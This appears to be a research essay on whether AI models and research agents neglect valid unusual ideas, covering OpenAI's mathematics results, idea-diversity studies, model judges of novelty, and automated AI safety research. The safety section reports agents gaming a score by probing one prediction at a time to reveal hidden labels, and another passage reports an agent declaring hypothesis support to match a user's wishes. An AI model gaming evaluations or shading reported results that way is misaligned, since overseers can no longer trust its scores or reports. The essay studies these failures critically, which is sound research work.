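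The release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which is roughly that some problems with many simultaneous constraints are very hard to solve even approximately (Quanta Magazine, *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof*, 2026). Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years, sent her first impressions to her husband, Scott Aaronson. She wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test" (Aaronson, *The Mathocalypse*, 2026). A code here is a redundant way of writing down a possible solution, so that testing a few positions can expose errors. Moshkovitz added that the new code was neither the long code nor the short code, two codes already known in the field.

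She still thinks there may be a proof using another code, the half-space code, which she considers natural. If so, the model used an approach that experts found strange when a more natural one was available. That is good evidence that the argument is novel, but the model may still have assigned it a high probability.

Moshkovitz also found the paper almost impossible to read without AI help, with irrelevant citations and earlier results used without explanation. A referee who had only the text might well have given up on it. The Lean version establishes that the proof is correct however implausible it looks to a reader, a protection that unusual correct reasoning lacks when a person or a learned scorer judges it.

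Other results in the release suggest the same thing. According to Aaronson, the new method for multiplying n-by-n matrices takes about n^2.25 steps and uses a completely different approach from the earlier n^2.373 method. The model also gave a positive answer to the Unitary Synthesis Problem, which Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg posed in 2007. The problem is whether a quantum computer can carry out any operation efficiently with the help of a suitable classical oracle, and most experts had expected the answer to be no. So the model was not simply following expert opinion, although a surprising answer doesn't show that the argument for it is unusual.

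The October release contained an algorithm for the Fourier transform, a basic operation in signal processing, that takes fewer than n log n steps. No known algorithm had done so since the 1960s. The gain was tiny, as the new algorithm only reduces the log n factor to approximately (log n)^0.9999999999999. An outside check is limited here because a proof checker can confirm that the algorithm works, but not whether a much better one remains to be found.

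Fortnow's *OpenAI Math* (2026), a catalogue of part of the release, also lists a proof that Borsuk's conjecture fails in dimension nine. The conjecture is that any bounded set in n-dimensional space can be cut into n + 1 pieces of smaller diameter. Mathematicians have known since 1993 that it fails in some high dimensions. We cannot tell from a counterexample's existence alone how far the argument behind it departs from known methods.

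There is still little expert opinion on how novel the arguments are. Aaronson wrote a day after the October release, when people had understood almost none of the proofs. Some specialists have reacted mainly to the importance of the problems. Yuen (2026), in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, describes mixed feelings about an August result on a question he had worked on for a couple of years as a graduate student. Experts have had more time to assess the unit distance result from May. Quanta Magazine (2026) calls it innovative and notes that people substantially improved on it within weeks.

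### How OpenAI's models searched

Constantin reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, and that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. If that covers all the work on a problem, a checker can't have picked these proofs out of millions of rollouts, and the model must have reached its unfamiliar arguments fairly readily.

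It is also unclear how much the proof checker guided the search. OpenAI published some papers before it had Lean versions of them and promised to add more Lean versions, so for those results at least, formal checking came after the argument. While reasoning, the model may have relied largely on its own judgement to decide which ideas to pursue. If so, the proofs are evidence against any claim that self-guided search always loses unusual correct reasoning.

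The figure of 4,000 supplies part of the denominator, the number of problems attempted, that Epoch AI had found missing from such announcements. If each family of results answers one problem, the model succeeded on about 9% of the 4,000. OpenAI had disclosed less about *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026), its selection of ten results in August. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's Noam Brown as saying the company had also tried other major problems without success, but Willison (2026) pointed out that it had not said how many.

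Even a full count of failures would not show what share of valid lines of reasoning the searches discarded. On the other 91% or so of problems, the model may have started a correct argument and dropped it, never thought of one, or faced a problem far beyond its ability. Nobody can list the valid proofs of an open conjecture the way a program can list every solution to a Countdown puzzle.

It would help somewhat if mathematicians could search the models' discarded attempts for sound ideas, but OpenAI has not released them. For the August results, it published walkthroughs in which, as Willison explains, a model uses unpublished reasoning to reconstruct how each proof came together. In October it added ten summaries of the model's reasoning. An account of how a successful proof came together is unlikely to include many of the other valid approaches that the model abandoned.

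All these searches also had an exact way to check their results. A finished proof or a fast program can convince a sceptic, but most research questions have no exact check that could show an idea was good when everyone found it implausible.

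## Research ideas that models propose and judges pick

People or models have to choose among research ideas by judgement before anyone has done the research, which may take months. They can therefore miss a good but unusual idea because no model proposes it or no judge picks it.

### How closely machine ideas cluster

Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, gave research agents five related papers at a time and asked for a new idea. The first version of the study covered 37,802 machine learning ideas from six models and four agent frameworks (programs that make a model plan, criticise or debate its ideas). A later version covered 219,655 ideas from five models and five frameworks, in 12 fields from medicine to sociology. The instructions strongly encouraged originality, and one framework's prompt asked for ideas "very innovative and unlike anything seen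 before".

To measure variety, Tang and Yang used an embedding model, which turns each text into a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get lists that point in similar directions. The breadth of a set of n ideas is the average cosine distance over all pairs,

breadth = 2 / (n(n − 1)) · Σ (1 − cos θ_ij),

where θ_ij is the angle between ideas i and j. In the later version, machine ideas had a breadth of 0.554 and human papers from the same research areas had 0.599.

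The machine figure is 7.5% lower, a modest difference. Since 1 − cos θ is half the square of the straight-line distance between two vectors of length one, the typical straight-line distance between two ideas is only about 4% shorter. Machine ideas were narrower in 11 of the 12 fields, all except mathematics. The first version found a much larger gap, with average distances of 0.16 to 0.18 for machine ideas and 0.23 for human papers. Even in computer science, the later version found a difference of only 0.032, so the size of the gap depends heavily on how researchers define an area and prepare the texts.

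Rare ideas also have little effect on an average distance. If one idea in a thousand were completely unlike the others, at a distance of 1 from each, it would raise the breadth only from 0.554 to 0.555. Embeddings depend heavily on topic and vocabulary, so "A affects B" and "A does not affect B" may have almost the same embedding, although they contradict each other. Lee and colleagues found a similar weakness in mathematics, where such measures could not distinguish a new method from a new wording.

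Machine ideas were also more similar to the five starting papers than later human work was. In the first version, their average similarity to those papers was 0.92, compared with 0.88 for human papers that cited at least two of the five. This comparison puts the agents at a disadvantage, because a person who cites two of the papers has usually read many others. In the later version, agents that could search the literature produced ideas less similar to the starting papers than a single prompt without search did, so the set-up explains some of the similarity.

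Only 10.5% of the machine ideas had a research question absent from the five papers, while 90.4% used a method absent from them. Tang and Yang think the new methods are mostly modifications and recombinations of existing ones. In one example, they gave five frameworks the same papers on neural networks for graphs, including one about random walks and one about polynomial attention. Three of the five proposals, named PolyWalker, PolyWalk-LR and AdaptiveWalk-GNN, combined random walks with polynomial methods.

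Tang and Yang also estimate that machine ideas would have less impact, since the published papers closest to them have fewer citations. This estimate is unreliable, because it barely predicts the citations of real papers (rank correlation 0.155).

### Twelve models reading the same papers

A laboratory might hope to get more varied ideas by asking several models. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, tested this with 12 models from Anthropic, Google, Moonshot AI and OpenAI. Each model read 102 papers and wrote ten new hypotheses for each one, in separate attempts. The table gives the average cosine similarity between two hypotheses:

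| Pair of hypotheses | Materials science | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Same paper, same model | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Same paper, two models from one company | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Same paper, models from different companies | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Different papers | 0.39 | 0.30 |

Hypotheses from different companies' models were nearly as alike as repeated attempts by one model. Bisht and colleagues also computed the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct items a set contains. In materials science, ten hypotheses from one model scored 2.9, and ten from ten different models scored 3.6. Ten hypotheses about ten different papers scored only 6.5, so 6.5 is a more realistic ceiling than ten.

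The ideas are similar mostly because they start from the same paper. In materials science, sharing a paper raises similarity by 0.25 even when the models come from different companies, and using the same model adds only another 0.08. A dozen scientists who had to extend one paper would also write about the same materials and measurements, but the experiment has no human group for comparison. The prompt narrowed the choice further by asking for a hypothesis based on a gap or open question that the paper identified. The result is good evidence that switching models adds little variety under one prompt, but it does not show that models' ideas are less varied than people's.

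### Agents that carry out whole studies

Agents can vary more when they analyse data. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) had two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, each analyse 20 times whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. 73 human teams had already studied this question with the same data. Claude Code fitted about 53 statistical models per run and Codex about 18, compared with about 16 per team in a sample of 20 human teams.

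Alizadeh and colleagues then compared the fitted models on 174 possible decisions, such as which countries to include. For each pair of models, they divided the number of decisions both had made by the number at least one had made. The median was about 0.45 for pairs of human models and for pairs from Claude Code, but 0.70 for pairs from Codex. Their conclusion that Codex matched human diversity is therefore better supported by the number of analyses it ran than by how much those analyses differed.

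No agent model was identical to a human one. The agents' plans included methods that none of the sampled human plans named, such as ordered logit, a regression for ranked answers. But each agent included Eastern Europe in at most 10% of its runs, compared with 25% of the human teams. These results are good evidence that agents do not always settle on one standard analysis, but they come from a single question with a fixed dataset, and many of Claude Code's models were checks on one preferred analysis.

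*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a much larger experiment, which Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues reported in a preprint in November 2026. For twelve weeks, 936 agents run by 35 human laboratories shared a preprint server, wrote 936 studies and reviewed each other's work. Two Gemini models then compared 202 of the studies with similar human preprints, with authorship hidden. On a ten-point scale, the agents' studies scored 2.01 points higher for experimental rigour and 0.39 points lower for novelty.

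The difference was far larger in continual learning, which is about teaching a model new tasks without making it forget old ones:

| | 125 agent studies | 166 human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem setting | 20% | 90% |
| Proposed a fix that beat the strongest baseline | 11% | 76% |

Major conferences, which look for exactly these contributions, had accepted all the human papers, while the agent studies had not gone through that selection. The human operators also chose the research topics, and most experiments used models with at most 14 billion parameters. The small novelty gap in the blinded comparison is weaker evidence still, because both judges saw only text, and all 21 text-only judge set-ups the project tested failed a simple check that used scrambled words.

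In one of the project's controlled trials, agents that could see each other's scores crowded around an early leader instead of exploring. Sharing scores can therefore narrow the range of ideas a group produces, even if each agent could have produced more varied ideas alone.

### Other explanations for the clustering

If models favour likely text and training strengthens this tendency, their ideas would cluster. Bisht and colleagues attribute the clustering to preference training, because it pulls answers towards what human raters already believe. But they didn't test base models, and shared prompts, starting papers or pretraining data could have the same effect.

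The prompt matters. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave agents the literature of four research areas up to the end of 2025. Each of six models wrote sets of 300 proposals under several conditions. In one, the agents knew only the general area. In another, each agent received a topic and could read other agents' earlier proposals.

A judge model compared each proposal with similar ones from the same set. It checked whether they shared a type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach or research plan, with more weight on the parts that human papers rarely share. Idea diversity is the weighted share of these parts that no similar proposal had in common. The table shows results for five of the models in machine learning systems:

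| Source of ideas | General area only | Assigned topics and earlier proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 34.9% | 71.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 16.9% | 53.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33.1% | 82.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 31.9% | 78.0% |
| K2 Horizon | 48.6% | 84.6% |

Human papers from 2026 scored 85.0%. The new instructions raised diversity by 36 to 49 percentage points without changing the models' weights, and K2 Horizon nearly reached the human figure. The comparison with human papers favours the models, since a set of 5,188 papers is more likely to contain close neighbours than a set of 300 proposals, but the increase within each model is still large. A model may propose similar ideas by default and yet produce others when someone gives it a different starting point, much as the Countdown models could finish solutions that they no longer started.

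*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) similarly reports that, in its development runs, the kind of research an agent did changed with the one or two sentences that set its area. Adding background on the same problem seems to have much less effect. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), Bao, Wu and colleagues took research problems from preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, removed the original hypotheses, and asked 26 models to propose their own. The proposals hardly changed when the models read the paper's introduction instead of a short summary.

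Bao and colleagues also found that two models from the same company were no more alike than two from different companies. This counts against the idea that each company's own tuning causes the clustering. Shared pretraining data could explain it, but so could a style of preference training that all the companies use.

### Base models and reasoning models

A better test compares a base model with its trained version on the same problems. Bao and colleagues did this for null hypotheses, which predict that an expected effect is absent. In one example, the human authors predicted that changing what people see on social media for six months would not alter their dislike of the opposing party. GPT-4o and o3 both predicted that it would have an effect.

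Human authors seldom propose null hypotheses, and models propose them even less often. On problems from journal articles published in 2026, about 1.0% of the human hypotheses were null, compared with at most 0.35% for any model. If preference training were the main cause, base models should propose many more null hypotheses than tuned ones. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-4B proposed 71% fewer than its base model, and that of Ministral-3B proposed 91% fewer. But the tuned version of OLMo-3-7B proposed 3% more than its base.

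Two of the three pairs fit the training explanation, both with large drops. However, null hypotheses are so rare that the percentages may rest on few cases, and the test does not measure how varied the other ideas were. Scientists also publish few null results, so a model could learn to avoid them from pretraining data, before any tuning. Karouzos and colleagues found that fine-tuning removed much of Olmo 3's variety on other tasks, so a similar loss in research ideas is plausible, but these three pairs do not show how large it is.

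Developers usually train reasoning models with reinforcement learning, which the earlier experiments found can narrow a model's solutions. But Bao and colleagues found that the hypotheses of seven reasoning models ranged more widely than those of 19 ordinary chat models. They found no significant difference in range between the reasoning models and human authors.

The two groups also differ in size, age and data, so this does not show that reinforcement learning broadened the models' ideas. Long reasoning before the answer might add variety by itself, since it gives random sampling more chances to change what the model proposes. The measure also pools hypotheses from many papers, so a model could score well by proposing different ideas for different problems, even if it proposed nearly the same idea each time it saw the same problem. Bisht and colleagues measured this repetition on a single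 problem.

Larger samples offer some support for the low-probability explanation. Zhong and colleagues increased two models' sets from 300 proposals to the number of papers in the field, 4 to 17 times more. The share of human ideas that the proposals matched rose slowly and levelled off far below the human level. We would expect this if the models gave most of those ideas very little probability, but also if they lacked the knowledge to form them at all.

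Clustering alone does not show whether a valid idea was improbable, out of the model's reach, or irrelevant to the prompt. Researchers could separate these cases with open models by measuring how much probability a model gives to good ideas that people published after its training ended, then repeating the measurement on the base version and each later stage of training.

### Which ideas scientists would pursue

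Even a varied set of proposals can become narrow once people choose from it. Bao and colleagues asked the preprints' authors to rate machine-generated hypotheses about their own research problems. The scientists scored each hypothesis from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and their willingness to pursue it. Of the 6,749 who took part, 5,259 supplied 25,139 usable sets of ratings.

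Scientists were more willing to pursue hypotheses that resembled their own. They rated these hypotheses as more feasible and probable, but less novel. In the statistical model, each extra point of probability was associated with 0.31 more points of willingness, compared with 0.13 for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty.

Suppose two hypotheses are equally feasible and equally close to a scientist's own work:

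| | Probability | Novelty | Contribution to willingness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar hypothesis | 7 | 4 | 7 × 0.31 + 4 × 0.12 = 2.65 |
| Unusual hypothesis | 5 | 8 | 5 × 0.31 + 8 × 0.12 = 2.51 |

The judge picks the familiar hypothesis, although the other is twice as novel on the scale and only two points less probable. Bao and colleagues suggest that this kind of choice could explain why research fields contract as scientists adopt AI, even if reasoning models propose ideas as varied as people's.

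The preference may be reasonable. A scientist with money for one experiment has good reason to want it to work, and a paper's author may know why a strange hypothesis is wrong. The respondents also knew that the hypotheses came from AI, and senior scientists were less willing to pursue them even at the same ratings. The survey shows what scientists say they would choose, but not which of the ideas they passed over were good.

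### Model judges and novelty

Automated research systems often use a model to choose among ideas because asking experts is slow. Bao and colleagues compared three model judges' scores with the scientists' ratings, and the correlation was at most 0.35 for every judge on every quality. The judges scored nearly every idea in the upper middle of the scale, whereas the scientists gave weak ideas low ratings. A search that keeps only the few ideas with the highest scores is therefore choosing largely by small differences that may be noise.

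The judges also rated machine ideas as more novel than the authors' own. DeepSeek-R1 gave the machine ideas an average of 7.30 and the authors' ideas 6.20, while Gemini 2.5 Flash gave them 6.67 and 4.36. If the judges simply preferred familiar text and treated familiar ideas as less novel, we would expect the opposite result. They may be responding to confident wording or to the words people use when they claim novelty. Either way, a system that rewards novelty as these judges rate it would tend to favour machine proposals over human ones.

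Bao and colleagues tested whether perplexity and related measures of how unlikely a text is could identify the more novel of two hypotheses rated by the same scientist. The measures did so only about as often as chance. A search that favoured text just for being unlikely would therefore not have found the ideas that experts considered novel.

Judges did somewhat better when they compared two hypotheses directly, choosing the same one as the scientist 53% to 61% of the time. However, their choices changed when the question was reworded with the same meaning. By comparison, independent reviewers of conference papers agreed on which of two papers was better about 61% of the time. Human judgement is also noisy, so even a perfect judge could not match every expert's choice.

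Bao and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B as a judge on the scientists' preferences. Its biology version correctly chose the more novel of two hypotheses 69% of the time, compared with 49% for the best of three leading general-purpose scorers. But such a judge learns what scientists currently value. If developers used it to choose ideas by probability or feasibility, it could reproduce the same preference for familiar work at a much larger scale.

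Instructions can also change which conclusion an agent draws from its own results. When Alizadeh and colleagues told agents to select the results that best fitted the hypothesis, the share of Claude Code's runs that declared support for it rose from 10% to 90%, while the distribution of its estimates hardly changed. Codex's share rose only from 15% to 25% (from three to five of 20 runs). Varied analyses are of limited use if the agent chooses among them based on what the user hopes to hear.

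### Proposals that no human paper matched

In IdeaTaste, Zhong and colleagues compared the models' proposals with papers that the same research communities published in 2026. On average, the proposals matched a human idea 18% as often as other human papers did. They matched the problems far more often than the approaches or plans.

A low match need not be a fault, since a proposal without a counterpart might be an opportunity that people had missed. To find out, Zhong and colleagues asked eleven reviewers to rate 96 proposals and 96 human papers without knowing which were which. The table gives average scores out of 100:

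| | Overall rating | Feasibility | Expected success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine proposals with a human counterpart | 39.2 | 66.2 | 54.2 |
| Machine proposals without one | 37.9 | 61.5 | 46.6 |
| Human papers with a machine counterpart | 50.0 | 74.5 | 69.0 |
| Human papers without one | 49.0 | 76.3 | 72.4 |

Zhong and colleagues conclude that the unmatched proposals are weaker directions, not overlooked opportunities. This may well be right on average, but the two groups differ by only about one point in overall rating. The larger difference is in expected success, which is a prediction. Scientists in the other survey also tended to consider unfamiliar ideas less likely to be true. A reviewer may expect an approach to fail only because they have never seen it work.

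The human papers had a further advantage because they describe projects that people had chosen, completed and written up. This excludes ideas that failed along the way, whereas the proposals had not been filtered in this way. Reviewers also recognised 86% of the proposals as machine-written, so the blinding was only partly effective. Averages are again a poor guide to the best cases. Proposals from DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 63.5 for contribution, compared with 54.0 for the human papers, although reviewers gave them a lower chance of success.

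### Ideas rated before and after the work

The direct way to check an idea's rating is to carry out the idea. Zhong and colleagues cite two studies by Si and colleagues in which experts first rated model ideas above human ones, but the advantage narrowed after people carried out the ideas. This suggests that reviewers overrate some model ideas when they see only the proposal, perhaps because fluent writing can make practical problems hard to notice until someone tries the idea.

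Some of this could happen without any bias towards fluent writing. As in Dalal and colleagues' analysis of noisy search, luck inflates the highest ratings, so they tend to fall when measured again. The model ideas started ahead, so their ratings had further to fall, although their original lead might have been partly real.

Executing the highly rated ideas shows whether they were as good as they looked, but to learn whether judges reject good unusual ideas, researchers would also have to execute a random sample of the rejected ones. Suppose judges keep the top 10 of 100 ideas and 4 of those succeed. If 5 of the other 90 would also have succeeded, the judges did far better than chance but still rejected more than half of the good ideas, which a study that executed only the top 10 would not show.

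### People crowd too

Human researchers also follow each other. *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge* (2026) argues that whole fields can become stuck with inherited methods and concepts, and that AI might help them escape. For instance, a model could try old mathematical tools on current problems far more exhaustively than any person could. On this view, models should be compared with real scientists, whose choices are also constrained by careers, funders and habits, so models do not need to be very adventurous to add something.

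Bisht and colleagues accept that individual scientists are biased, but argue that science as a whole corrects them through replication, criticism and rivalry between groups. Their experiment suggests why adding more models might not provide the same correction. If ten laboratories consult ten models and get nearly the same suggestion, they may wrongly treat the answers as independent opinions. But this depends on the laboratories asking similar questions, and the IdeaTaste results show that different instructions can make the suggestions considerably more varied.

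Ideas close to existing work are also useful. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) argues that AI could produce a lot of value by exploring variations within established frameworks, even if it never produced a conceptual revolution. Many studies in the 936-agent project diagnosed problems without proposing a solution, and only 22.6% of all the studies reported support for their main hypothesis. Such results can save other researchers from repeating a failed approach if the analysis is sound.

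Whether agents' local work harms a field depends on what it replaces. If agents test variations that nobody had time to test, the field gains results and loses nothing. If funders and laboratories move people and computing power to the questions that agents handle well, fewer people remain to pursue the others. Bisht and colleagues cite Hao and colleagues' study of 41.3 million papers, which is consistent with this worry. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers, but AI adoption was associated with a 4.63% fall in the range of topics scientists collectively studied.

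## The cost for automated safety research

Developers may rely on AI safety research when they decide whether to release a powerful system, so a missed idea could do more harm there than in most fields. Some safety research produces a number that can serve as an outside check, such as how often a model lies on a test. There is no such check when the research produces an argument, for instance that a model will behave well in situations nobody can test.

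### Nine agents on a problem with a score

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that they had given research agents a safety problem called weak-to-strong supervision, which is how to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. This resembles people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. In their setup, a teacher with half a billion parameters judged which of two chat responses was better, and a student with 4 billion parameters learned from those judgements.

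The score is the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy of a student trained on true labels − teacher's accuracy)

In the experiment, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents working in parallel reached 0.97 in five days, which took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000. If the teacher scored 60% and a student trained on true labels scored 80%, those PGRs would mean accuracies of 64.6% and 79.4%.

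The gap probably overstates the agents' advantage. They could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so they were partly selecting methods that happened to suit the test data. Some also cheated by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether the score rose, which revealed the true label. The researchers had not foreseen the ways the agents cheated.

The methods also transferred unevenly. The best one worked on mathematics and programming data too, while another worked on mathematics but failed on programming. Wen and colleagues tried a third method, with a PGR of 0.78, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It gained half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect they drew too little information from the larger model, because they prompted it only for a one-letter choice between responses.

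To study variety, Wen and colleagues ran two teams of nine agents. Each agent in the directed team started from a different, loosely described research direction, while agents in the undirected team chose their own. Claude sorted every idea into one of eleven families, such as data filtering or self-training, and the researchers measured variety as the entropy of the families in use across the agents at each point. The undirected team soon concentrated on a few families, especially self-training. The directed team kept its variety, improved faster and finished with a higher score.

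This is the most direct evidence that narrowing can harm safety research, but it comes from only one team of each kind. The assigned directions also gave the agents information as well as variety, and a list of workable directions might have helped even a team that soon converged. In smaller development runs, Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance. This did much worse than loose directions, partly because the pool was itself heavily skewed towards self-training.

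Overlap Density, one of the agents' methods, had a PGR of 0.75, and Wen and colleagues call it "alien". It keeps the half of the training examples whose weak labels best fit the strong model's internal representation of the text. An example scores well if a simple classifier can predict its label from that representation, if similar examples have the same label, if it has many close neighbours, and if the teacher was moderately sure of the label, at about 89% to 11%, rather than almost certain. Because of this last criterion, a filter that kept only the most confident labels would have chosen a different set.

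Overlap Density shows that agents can propose methods that surprise experts, although it is built from standard tools and the researchers could understand it. Nobody measured how often Claude proposes it, so, like the unit distance proof, it may have surprised people without being improbable for the model.

### What a shared favourite costs

Suppose nine agents each independently choose one of eleven families to try. If they all share a favourite, which each agent picks 70% of the time, and they pick each of the other ten families 3% of the time, the chance that at least one agent tries a given unusual family is 1 − 0.97^9, or about 24%. If every family were equally likely, the chance would be 1 − (10/11)^9, or about 58%. If someone assigned the agents nine different families at random, it would be 9/11, or about 82%.

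| How the agents choose | Chance that a given unusual family is tried | Families tried, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 70% for the favourite, 3% for each other family | 24% | 3.4 |
| All eleven equally likely | 58% | 6.3 |
| Nine different families, assigned at random | 82% | 9 |

Real agents choose many times. If each made twenty choices at the original odds, the team would have a 99.6% chance of trying the unusual family at least once, so the shared favourite would mostly delay that. But agents that see each other's scores may move towards the leading family. If the unusual family's share fell to 0.3%, the team's 180 choices would have only a 42% chance of including it.

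There are signs that this happens. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes a run in which the score rose steadily while one agent abandoned its own experiment to copy a competitor's. In *Fork-and-Flush*, Papailiopoulos (2026) found that separate runs of the same agent often stay in different "idea basins" and level off at quite different scores.

One attempt may also be too few to judge an idea. Wen and colleagues point out that a sound idea can fail at first because of unstable training, which an agent could see in the logs and fix. A search guided only by scores might drop the whole family of related ideas.

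### Ten alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) provides the best evidence against a large cost on measurable tasks. The study covered ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models, including deception, compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). For each kind, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 proposed training methods for up to 48 hours. Each method was tried in about 30 minutes of training on one processor and scored on three to five tests.

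The top-scoring method beat the untrained model on a hidden test for all ten failures. The researchers also collected 30 ideas for seven of the failures from 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical safety research. After an average of 6.4 hours of searching, the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison favours the agents, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores.

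The agents' methods varied very little. On sycophancy, 98% of them trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach already dominant in the literature. On power seeking, 95% trained the model to prefer one response over another. On two of the failures, the agents still switched to a different kind of training once it scored better.

If this narrowness cost much, giving the agents researchers' ideas to start from should have helped. Across 30 runs that started from a human idea and 30 that did not, performance was about the same. Chen and colleagues also tested variety within a team, using jailbreaks and seven runs of each kind:

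| Starting point for the five agents | Variety at the start |
|---|---|
| One human idea, shared by all five | 1.5 bits |
| A different human idea for each agent | 1.9 bits |

Teams given five different ideas lost their advantage within about 20 methods. In the second half of the runs, both they and the teams given no human idea had an entropy near 0.4 bits, out of a possible 3. A search has about that entropy when it uses one family of methods 92% of the time and another 8%. The two groups' scores did not clearly differ, though the teams without a human idea finished slightly ahead.

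The result is reassuring about the default search, but it is weak evidence of what a team would find if its search stayed varied. The April agents received loose directions and kept exploring them. The August agents received specific ideas, with permission to drop them after a fair try, and soon did much the same things as the other agents. The August experiment therefore mostly compared one narrow search with another.

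In a smaller experiment on sycophancy and power seeking, agents could train a method only if a judge model with web search rated it surprising enough given earlier work. The winning methods' novelty scores rose from 39 to 64 on sycophancy and from 42 to 66 on power seeking, well above the human ideas' scores of 36 and 41. On the tests the agents were optimising, the search with this filter did better than the ordinary one on sycophancy and about as well on power seeking.

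The results were different in a separate audit with Petri, a tool in which one model invents conversations to provoke bad behaviour and a judge model rates the responses. The unusual method for power seeking was far safer than the ordinary one, while the unusual method for sycophancy was barely better than no training. The evidence is limited because there was only one filtered search per failure, but the power-seeking result suggests that the default search missed at least one better method. The search's own tests would not have shown this, because the two methods scored about the same on them.

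Chen and colleagues also found that a typical search reached about 80% of its final score in the first quarter of the run, and they call this exploratory phase the productive part. This is weak evidence that variety helps, because most searches improve fastest early and the average variety fell only slightly afterwards.

The choice of score may matter more than the variety of methods. When a team optimised for a single test of resistance to prompt injection (instructions hidden in the data a model reads), its winning method closed 70.9% of the gap to a perfect score on that test. On two other tests of the same failure, the method closed 2.0% of the gap on one and widened it by 11.9% on the other. A varied search would not have fixed this, because the winner would still have been whichever method did best on that one test.

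### Agents that choose the same projects

In these experiments, people had already chosen the problem, but agents can crowd together much more when they choose their own. In *Dear autonomous researcher*, Fantl (2026) summarises a study by Averroes Labs in which 120 agents each picked an AI safety project. Their choices were as crowded as if they had been spread evenly across about 60 projects. When the same agents used a weighted random draw instead of choosing freely, that figure rose to about 890.

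That is more projects than there were agents, so it cannot be a count of the projects they picked. It presumably reflects how often two agents would choose the same project. Among the 7,140 pairs that 120 agents can form, about 119 would share a project if the chance of a match were 1 in 60, and about eight would if it were 1 in 890.

For the draw, an agent divides its field into five to ten options and weights each by how much promising work it contains. A random number generator then picks an option according to the weights, and the agent repeats the process within that option until it reaches one concrete project. As a simplified example, suppose 120 agents all weight the same three options at 40%, 35% and 25%. If each agent took the highest-weighted option, all 120 would choose the same one, whereas with the draw about 48 would get the first, 42 the second and 30 the third.

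Taking the favourite option is like greedy decoding, and drawing one of the options is like sampling from the agent's full distribution. The agents had the same judgement in both cases, so much of the crowding must have come from how they turned it into a choice. Agents that listed their options and then took the best one were not clearly more spread out than agents with no help.

Asking a model to choose "at random" is not enough, because models produce non-uniform random numbers. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, retested 50 published claims about language models on newer models and found that 44% had expired, but this one had become stronger. Agents also seldom adopted the random draw on their own. Of 28 that came across only the study recommending it, one used it.

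Fantl writes that people spread out across projects far more than agents do. But Averroes Labs could not measure what is lost by sending agents to projects they rated below their favourite, so the study shows that agents crowd onto the same projects, but not that the projects they neglect are good.

### Judging proposals without a score

Wen and colleagues question whether agents need good research taste or only need to try a wide variety of ideas. Variety may be enough when experiments are quick and scored, and models can also be good at choosing experiments. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models and human experts eight fixed research problems and measured how much compute each needed to reach the same result. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

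Without a score, someone has to judge which ideas deserve the effort. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tests whether models can do this for safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten safety researchers rated them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings. In the final test, a model has to predict which proposal in each of 92 pairs the researcher preferred.

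The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose correctly 60% of the time. Human experts score an estimated 77%, and guessing would give 50%. Because 19 models were tested on only 92 pairs, the best score could reach about 60% partly by luck. But Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, which suggests some real ability. All the other models scored close enough to 50% that they might have been guessing.

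Some of the models' mistakes had little to do with the quality of the research. Changing the order of the two proposals could shift a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. An automated search using such a judge would discard many proposals for irrelevant reasons, whether or not they were unusual.

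The human labels are uncertain too. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes per proposal, which fits the study's schedule. The commenter argued that neither the researchers nor the models had enough time or tools to form a considered opinion. Before discussion and filtering, researchers agreed with each other's preferences only 53% of the time.

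To get more reliable labels, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident and had rated the two proposals at least two points apart. That probably removed many proposals that divide experts, which are likely to include good unusual ideas. The test also counts agreement with the researcher as correct, so a model that chose a good idea the researcher had underrated would lose a point. TASTE can therefore show that models are poor substitutes for expert judges, but not how often models or experts reject good unusual work.

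### How agreeing analyses can share an omission

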